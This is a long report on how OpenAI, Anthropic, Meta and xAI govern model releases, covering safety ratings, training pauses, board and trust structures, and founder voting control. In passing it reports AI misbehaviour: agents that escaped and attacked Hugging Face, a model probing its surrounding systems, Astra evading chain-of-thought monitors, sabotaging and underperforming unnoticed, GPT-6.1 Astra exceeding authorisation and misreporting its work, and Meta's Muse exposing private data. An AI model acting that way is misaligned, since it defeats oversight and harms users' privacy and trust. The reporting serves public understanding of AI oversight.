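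On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

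The case for releasing Astra rested on different evidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Because Astra still did not refuse about one disguised request in 12, OpenAI also used automated filters and restricted access.

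OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The Safety Advisory Group applies the same test before it recommends a release, so it presumably reached that finding, but OpenAI did not say so. OpenAI also did not say whether Altman made the final decision himself, and it mentioned no action by the committee. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research evaluated Astra's alignment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but the framework gives outside testers no power to block a release.

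OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to open it later to more people who defend computer systems. The restrictions had a commercial cost. OpenAI told customers that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but that in software using OpenAI's API the task would stop. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools for outside customers, at what it called a "significant compute cost".

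The least reassuring finding comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors partly depend on. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The finding still weakens the other evidence somewhat, because good behaviour in a test is less convincing from a model that can hide its reasons, and because OpenAI had described monitoring as a second layer of defence in case alignment failed.

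### The second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI responded much faster to the September incident than it had in July. Its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still in progress, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported, so work resumed in early October.

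On-call staff could have paused the affected run under the August procedure. Stopping all comparable work for 11 days went far beyond that and presumably needed a decision by senior management. The accounts of the pause do not identify who made the decision or whether the committee, which by then included Paul Christiano, took part. OpenAI did not quantify the loss from the pause, but on 30 November it said it had stopped the work despite losing ground to competitors, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

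On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain, by then described as head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it fell short in how it reported its work to them. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", in Jain's word, than earlier models.

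This explanation is more specific than most of what OpenAI said about its other decisions that summer. A product manager might have given the same reason, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The decision therefore does not prove that OpenAI would give up a model that customers wanted and only the safety staff opposed. Jain gave the company's reasons but did not say who made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it.

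The announcement came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, but the loss was smaller than it would have been a month earlier. Astra itself had been on the market for less than four weeks, OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson promised more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The missing upgrade may have contributed to OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn, but competing models may have too, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

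A company can also keep using a model internally after shelving its release. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe internally too, but had an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra for research unless someone ordered them to stop.

### October to December

OpenAI spent much of the autumn making its emergency measures routine. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, a system that stops a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build an off switch for each project. On 18 November the company described its wider policy in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Throughout training, researchers must now make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI accepted that this would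 slow its releases, according to IT之家.

Neither change gave anyone new authority over releases. Stokel-Walker, writing the day after the policy appeared, still described the same decision chain.

Meanwhile OpenAI was selling more of the capability for which Astra had been rated Critical. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* attributed the commercial push to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and linked it to a dispute over safety. In August Brockman had told Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer for only eight months, that her time at OpenAI was ending.

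A company can push into cybersecurity without wanting weaker safeguards. Companies that defend computer networks need capable tools, and OpenAI argued that defenders should find flaws before attackers do. But when cybersecurity is a business, an executive can point to the cost of each delay or restriction, while the attacks it prevents do not appear in the accounts. The framework gives the decision to a chief executive who has to listen to both sides.

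### Internal checks or public pressure

There is decent evidence that OpenAI's internal checks worked. Astra had played no part in the July attack, and nobody outside the company knew how capable it was, yet OpenAI took no more than a day to announce its conclusion that the model might be Critical. It then delayed a product it could have sold, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had seen the model do anything wrong. The committee also seems to have acted without a public scandal, because the two delays that its chair, Zico Kolter, said it had requested came before any of the summer's incidents. Those delays therefore aren't evidence that it intervened in August or September.

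The July attack is the best evidence for the opposite view, that OpenAI changed course only when an incident forced it to. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later found in tests that the safeguards it was already using in its products, but had not applied to its own research, would have prevented the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that closely watching the records agents leave behind was "101 of agent monitoring".

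The framework did not clearly require more. It required security controls for a model rated High in cybersecurity, but safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale use inside the company. Stricter rules for development began at Critical, a level no model had reached before Astra. An advisory group that followed the document strictly might not have objected to the tests that went wrong in July.

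OpenAI's account of the August measures also changed. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training after the attack to strengthen its systems. The later account is easier to believe, because OpenAI had said in its August statement that some restrictions began immediately after the attack. US lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill on 10 August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article published by the office of Representative Ted Lieu.

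The July attack therefore best explains the two-week pause and the wider monitoring. The Critical rating fits the internal reading better, because it came from tests that OpenAI chose to run and a threshold it had set long before. The September pause partly supports both readings, because OpenAI's staff caught the problem themselves, but with a system the company had expanded after its earlier failure. The shelving is harder to classify because every safety decision OpenAI made was already attracting attention by then.

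OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its new monitoring switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the quick alert in September, because the engineers already knew about the July attack when they expanded the system.

The advisory group's papers would help most in deciding between the two readings. If its members asked for wider monitoring before July and executives refused, the fault lay with the people who make the final decisions. If they never asked, the assessment failed, and a chief executive who followed the group's advice more closely would have made no difference. OpenAI has not published the group's recommendations on Astra, the chief executive's replies or the committee's minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman ever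 overruled the group, which decisions he delegated, or whether the committee learned of the pauses before the public did.

OpenAI's employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, though the company may withhold very sensitive material. People outside the company have no such right. California's lawsuit may eventually bring some of these records into court, where a judge could compare the advice OpenAI's leaders received with what they did.

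## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its seven board seats

Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter. The founders started the company in 2021 with a conventional board and later let an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect some of the directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the founders kept a majority of the ordinary stockholder votes, and the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. But the trust probably can't fill the fourth of its seats without the consent of a board committee that includes a founder, and the director in that seat could cast the deciding vote in a dispute over a release.

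### How the trust works

Anthropic announced the details of the trust in 2023. The trust's five trustees hold Class T stock, special shares that let them elect and remove directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and they must use their powers to make sure Anthropic strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation.

Anthropic justified the trust with an argument about externalities, which are a transaction's effects on people outside it. Customers and suppliers can negotiate terms with Anthropic, but the general public has no contract with the company and can't charge it for the risks the public bears. Since directors answer only to stockholders, Anthropic created the trust as a stockholder that gains nothing when the share price rises.

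After a year-long search, the board chose the first trustees: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees but don't need their approval, according to Morley and colleagues.

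The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also give the trustees advance notice of some major actions. The company can go to court to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but nobody can sue on behalf of the public the trust is supposed to protect.

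The trust has no direct power over employees or models. In December 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus either. But a board majority can dismiss a chief executive, so the trust's real power depends on how many directors it can choose and replace.

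### Three years to a majority

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It was to gain the right to elect a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Under the company's charter, the right to elect a third would take effect on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

The trust first appointed a director on 29 May 2024, choosing Jay Kreps, the head of the data company Confluent. By then Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, according to Time. If the board had made its determination immediately, the trust would have been entitled to a third director by about January 2025. But it did not appoint its second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, until May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

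The trust was also short of trustees. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* listed three remaining trustees and two places still empty.

The trust's slow start in filling its board seats is better evidence that it was passive than that it was powerless. The trustees may have been looking carefully for good candidates, and no public dispute arose in which an extra vote would have mattered. But while the seats were empty, the trust had fewer directors who could question executives and learn how the company worked.

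The trust's appointees seem to have become a majority only in the spring of 2026, after Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Kreps resigned on 22 May, which apparently left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, so tied votes were possible for a time.

The trust's membership had also changed. Its newer members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group on frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for his newsletter thezvi, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke may be well placed to judge how AI will affect employment, but he would need expert advice to decide whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities, and many of the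 relevant experts work for Anthropic.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's new voting structure has five classes of shares. Anthropic set it out in a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. It filed the first public version, its *Form S-1* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial claim |
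|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust, with a single share | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a board majority | None |
| F | The founders' company, with a single share | 50.1 per cent on general matters | None |
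| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, has seven members: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Its Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so selling new shares can't weaken the founders' control. If stockholders hold ten billion Class A votes, the Class F share counts for about 10.04 billion, rising to about 12.05 billion if Anthropic later issues two billion more Class A shares.

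Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote inside the company, so any four of them can normally decide how to use the Class F share. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of three other founders to win a stockholder vote if every public investor opposes him. Some decisions need more than four founders. If the founders can't produce a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, who are the ordinary stockholders, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If Class A holders voted 60 to 40, for example, the overall result would also be 60 to 40.

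Each founder also holds about 243 million Class A shares, including some options and other shares they don't yet fully own, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price of $83, each holding was worth roughly $20 billion. A delay that lowered the share price by 2 per cent would cost each founder about $400 million. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so each would personally lose about $80 million of that. The pledge reduces their conflict of interest but does not remove it, because they may also care how much their charities receive.

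Anthropic acknowledges that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Investors evidently accepted this, since they paid more than the range Anthropic first proposed. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November.

The founders' special vote ends if too few of them remain in Founder LLC. A founder can lose membership by leaving, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders or successors remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also move to staggered three-year terms, with about a third of its seats up for election each year,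 according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### Who chooses the seventh director

News reports disagree about the trust's power over the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report based on a draft of the prospectus, reports that the trust would elect four directors and holders of Class F and Class A shares would elect three, with the Amodeis holding two of those three seats. After the listing, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also reported that the trust had four seats.

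Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives a different account, in which the trust elects three directors by itself and the stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

These accounts are compatible if the trust formally elects four directors but needs consent for one of them. Head Topics is a weak source on its own, because it used AI to help rewrite a CTV News report and rounded the founders' 50.1 per cent up to 51. But Mowshowitz also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. Anthropic also wrote on the cover of the prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove its directors, which allows for an exception. Most likely, the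 trust fills three seats freely and shares control of the fourth.

Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be fully independent. Anthropic used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Her one vote would give the founders control of the committee only if it were very small or other members sided with her.

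### A tied vote on delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, and the three directors whom the trust chose freely want three more months of tests. The three elected by stockholders, including the Amodeis, want to release it now, so the outcome depends on the seventh seat.

| Seventh seat | Vote | Who could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Held by someone who favours delay | 4–3 for delay | The trust and the committee together. The founders' Class F share has no vote on this seat |
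| Held by someone who favours release | 4–3 for release | The trust and the committee together. The trust cannot remove the director alone |
| Empty | 3–3 | The trust and the committee, if they agree on a candidate |

Under ordinary Delaware rules, a tied motion fails. A 3–3 board vote on releasing a model therefore lets the release go ahead if executives may proceed unless the board stops them, but blocks it if the board has to approve the release.

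Head Topics describes no tie-breaker for a deadlock between the trust and the committee over the seventh director. Delaware directors normally stay in office until someone replaces them, so a sitting director would probably remain, and an empty seat would stay empty. A Delaware court can appoint a custodian when a divided board threatens the company with irreparable injury and the stockholders cannot end the division. A dispute over three months of testing probably would not qualify, and the court case could easily last longer than the testing.

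If executives can release by default, an empty seat favours the founders, and the committee has less reason to compromise on a candidate. Before a dispute arises, though, both sides have reason to want a moderate, because either may later want to remove the director and be unable to. A seventh director whom neither side can dismiss alone might be the most independent person on the board.

Real directors may not vote in these blocs. Directors chosen by the trust owe the same legal duties as the others, and two former chief executives may well side with management. The founders might also be the ones who want a delay.

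The shared seat also makes it harder for the trust to force out the chief executive. Four of OpenAI's six directors could dismiss Altman in 2023 without anyone else's consent. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that year that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic. Under the shared arrangement, the trust could replace three directors with people determined to dismiss Amodei, but they would still need the vote of a fourth director whom the trust could not replace alone.

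### Overruling the trust

The trust's power also depends on who can change its terms. Under the original documents, the trustees could make important changes with the agreement of the stockholders, or of the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The failsafe also let a supermajority of stockholders make changes without the trustees. Anthropic said the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but it gave no percentages in its 2023 announcement.

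Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, which suggests that the founders cannot do it alone. He does not state the required percentage in his summary of this point, though it greatly affects how much help the founders would need.

If Anthropic counted the votes as it does on general matters, the Class F share would carry 50.1 per cent of them and Class A holders would have the other 49.9 per cent. To reach a hypothetical threshold of two thirds, the founders would need a third of the Class A votes. They would need half of the Class A votes for a threshold of 75 per cent, and 70 per cent of them for a threshold of 85 per cent. Some of these votes would come from the founders' own Class A shares.

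Employees also vote through their Class E shares on certain special matters. According to Mowshowitz, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Employees who have given up most of their potential fortune therefore have the most influence, so the group may be less concerned about the share price than employees would be in an ordinary vote.

In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, employees had to threaten to resign to overturn the board's decision. Anthropic's employees could instead help the founders change the trust through a formal vote, without endangering the company. But this gives the trustees less reason to expect to win a serious dispute if the founders and staff unite against them.

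The listing has also changed which stockholders could threaten the trust. Large investors might once have hoped to use the failsafe against the trustees, but Google and Amazon now hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no votes. If Mowshowitz is right, the people best able to overrule the trust are now inside the company.

The trust could become stronger if the founders leave. Class E shares expire with the Class F share, while the trust keeps its right to elect directors unless someone changes the Class T terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. But he expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic anticipates the most dramatic advances in AI, when a check on the founders would matter most.

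### Claude Mythos and the authority to release

Anthropic created a limited access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, a model particularly powerful at cybersecurity, instead of offering it to everyone. This is the company's best-known recent decision to hold back a product, and the trustees reportedly encouraged it.

The trustees' advice may have mattered, because executives find it hard to ignore people who can ask for information and choose directors, even if those people cannot give orders. But the limited release would be a stronger test of the trust if Amodei had wanted to sell the model widely and the trustees had stopped him, and nothing public suggests that he wanted to. Anthropic also says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. That also looks like a decision by management.

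When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how it "develops and deploys AI", but the check is indirect. In 2023 the company wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI. That expectation does not oblige anyone to ask the board, and neither that announcement nor Morley and colleagues' description of the trust mentions a compulsory board vote on releases.

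Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Serving on it gives both directors a clear reason to keep track of the company's tests. But to stop a risky release, they would still have to learn of it in time and persuade at least two more directors.

A rule requiring the board to approve every release above a stated level of danger would close much of this gap. A tied vote would then block a release instead of allowing it. In the earlier example, three directors could hold back the model until at least one of their opponents accepted that it was safe. Executives might reasonably object that three cautious directors could delay a useful product for months.

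### Investors who sell computing power

Google and Amazon each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other chip companies bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud computing and also develop AI models, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

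Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Its cloud agreements total about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. By November, its commitments to buy and lease had reached $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure.

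These contracts make a pause more expensive because Anthropic owes the payments whether it pauses or not, so pausing doesn't reduce its computing bill. Suppose a new model would bring in $3 billion in its first three months and need $1 billion of computing power. If Anthropic paid only for what it used, postponing the launch would cost it $2 billion in lost profit. Because it has already committed to the computing power, the delay costs the full $3 billion, unless it can use the idle chips for something else, such as safety tests.

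Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months. That is about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. However, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, it expected about $79 billion more from the public offering.

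Including the private sale, the total is roughly $237 billion, enough to cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's rate, before wages and other costs. Anthropic can therefore afford a pause of several months. A much longer one would be harder, because most of the commitments fall due later.

If a pause lowered Anthropic's share price by 2 per cent, Google would lose at least $2 billion on its stake. But it would still collect its minimum payments as a supplier, and it might win customers for its own models. Google would therefore not necessarily want Anthropic to hurry. A supplier with a fixed contract has less reason to oppose a pause than one whose income depends on how much Anthropic uses.

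Google and Amazon's Class N shares give them no ordinary stockholder votes. Their influence comes mainly from Anthropic's need for more computing power. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than it has ordered, and a supplier can vary the price and delivery date it offers.

Anthropic's own plans may put more commercial pressure on it than these investors do. Mowshowitz reports that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research. He also concluded that it would adopt outside evaluators on its own but slow down further only as part of an industry-wide effort. But at the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. In February, Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise to pause, and no published voting rule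 obliges it to keep this one.

### Critics and defenders

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. The trust's slow appointments, its limited control of the seventh seat and the possibility that insiders could rewrite its powers support these doubts.

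Anthropic's defenders value some of the same limits. When worried investors and customers asked after Altman's dismissal whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Hadfield also thought that Anthropic had designed the trust for stability. Unlike the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic's directors have duties to stockholders as well as to the public purpose, so investors have less reason to fear that the board would let the company collapse.

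The two sides disagree mainly about which failure is worse. If the trust could easily dismiss the founders, it might make a disastrous mistake, as many people think OpenAI's directors did, but if it can't, it might be unable to stop the founders from making one. In 2023, Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others.

Investors could also worry that directors protecting a social mission will use it for causes the investors did not expect. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* takes part of its title from the ice-cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. The sale agreement left an independent board in charge of Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several US states withdrew investments from Unilever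 in response. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the products. The independent board sued, and the parties later settled.

The dispute is a warning to both sides in the argument about Anthropic. The independent board imposed a cost on investors that few of them could have expected when Unilever bought the company. But the board could not enforce its decision, because Unilever controlled the business that had to carry it out.

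Anthropic's trust is in some ways better placed, because it elects directors of the whole company instead of supervising one brand inside a larger company. A majority of the board, four directors, can order executives to withhold a model and dismiss them if they refuse. The trust by itself can be sure of choosing only three directors.

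## Meta and xAI, where one founder decides

Mark Zuckerberg can choose Meta's entire board without anyone else's agreement. Elon Musk has the same power at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Each man is also his company's chief executive and board chair, and can replace anyone inside the company who could veto his decisions. At Anthropic, by contrast, any four of the seven founders can direct a majority of the ordinary stockholder votes, but a trust elects most of the directors.

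### The founders' votes

Both companies have Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares. They give him 61 per cent of the votes, though he holds about 13 per cent of the stock, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta*.

The attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after its annual meeting on 27 May imply a total of about 5.6 billion votes. Zuckerberg has about 3.4 billion of them, and he would keep his majority until Meta had issued about 1.2 billion more Class A shares, which is more than half the number outstanding now.

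Musk's control is even more secure. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX estimated that he would have 82.4 per cent of the votes after its stock-market listing. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves, and Musk owns around 94 per cent of those shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. Even if new Class A shares cut his overall vote below half, he could still choose most of the directors.

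In July 2025 Musk argued for more votes at Tesla, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. A group of fund overseers noted in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he therefore can't be removed without his own vote. This gives him far more power than he would have had at OpenAI, where he wanted four of the seven board seats in 2017.

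### What directors and other shareholders can still do

Meta's directors could overrule or dismiss Zuckerberg, but only until he used his votes to replace them. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk at all.

The boards of Musk's companies can still examine deals in which he has an interest on both sides. After Musk said that a merger of SpaceX and Tesla would be a "good idea", each company's board formed a special committee to study closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Such committees normally consist of directors with no stake in the deal and may win better terms for the other shareholders, but at SpaceX the members owe their seats to Musk's votes.

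SpaceX has also made it unusually hard for shareholders to sue. According to Mint, investors who together own less than 3 per cent of the stock cannot bring a lawsuit. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, 3 per cent would be worth $52.5 billion. The bylaws send most disputes to the Texas Business Court, and any claim the court cannot hear goes to arbitration. Shareholders may not bring class actions in court or in arbitration, so someone who lost $5,000 would have to pay for her own case.

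Courts may not uphold all of these rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that Supreme Court precedent substantially supports banning class actions in arbitration, but that banning them in court raises a different question. Lawyers interviewed for *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) said investors would certainly challenge the arrangement.

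Unhappy shareholders can sell, but law professor Ann Lipton said in The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights* that most portfolio managers would find it very difficult not to buy SpaceX because it would be such a large part of the market.

Musk also depends on outside money. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It also had a contract to sell computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals, for $1.25 billion a month. This gives investors and Anthropic some power over SpaceX in practice, but no formal say in how xAI tests or releases Grok.

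### xAI gives up its public benefit status

When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he incorporated it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder.

xAI ended this status by 9 May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its founding mission, as CNBC noted in a report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*. xAI did not announce the change. A year later, Musk's own lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI, according to a summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion.

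xAI has given no reason for the change and did not answer questions about it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that found the records, accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then dropping it. xAI may simply have wanted to avoid the reporting duty, since it never published an impact report. Its later mergers with X and SpaceX would also have been simpler without a public purpose to preserve, but there is no evidence that Musk was planning them in May 2024.

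The change probably had little effect on what xAI released, because Musk controlled the company either way. But it removed xAI's duty to let an outsider assess the company every year. Those assessments might have given the public information that no shareholder could demand.

### The delay of Muse

Meta uses the name Muse for two things. Muse Spark is a series of AI models, and Meta released the first in April 2026. Muse is a personal agent, a program that can use someone's email, calendar and payment accounts to carry out tasks. Meta delayed the agent, which some reports wrongly described as a model.

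Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said the company had postponed the agent in April to make it more secure. In June Meta hired three founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta released the agent in the United States on 8 September. The release included a second agent, Sentinel, which has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, according to Meta (2026).

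Shah said that Muse now met the company's minimum requirements for safety, security and privacy. But in the week of the launch, employees were still reporting serious flaws. In one case, the agent was asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and it got round its restrictions and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* does not establish whether Zuckerberg knew of these reports when Meta went ahead with the launch.

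By November people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. In Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), one employee said Muse had sent him two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather, though he had never discussed banking with it. He feared they were someone else's, but Muse may have made them up, as it had done with information about other users' purchases. Muse reminded another employee about a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, to which the employee had not knowingly given it access. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default.

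The delay did not make Muse safe enough to prevent these problems. It may have prevented worse ones, but Meta has not published test results for the April version that would allow a comparison.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

Anyone could download Meta's earlier Llama models and run them on their own computers, because Meta had published their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark. People could use the model free through Meta's website and app, and selected partners could build on it through a private preview. The article *Life After Llama* notes that Meta also withheld the model's size, its design and the data used to train it. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

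Keeping the weights private lets Meta add safeguards later or cut off a dangerous user, but it also keeps competitors from copying the model. A founder who wanted only one of these benefits would get both, so the decision is poor evidence of his motives.

Zuckerberg could change this policy whenever he liked, but Meta cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The company can still publish a restricted model's weights later, so a second person's consent would matter much more before an open release than before a restricted one.

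### xAI's gas turbines

xAI's best-documented deployment dispute concerns electricity. The company uses natural gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power data centres. Opponents have threatened or brought lawsuits alleging that it operated the turbines without the required permits. SpaceX told investors in its June filing that it had obtained the permits, but that the outcome of the lawsuits was uncertain.

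It also warned that it could not use power sources the data centres need if a court ordered it to stop or if it lost the permits. People with no vote at SpaceX could therefore interrupt xAI's work by enforcing environmental law. They could do so without showing that Grok was unsafe, though winning would not make Grok safer.

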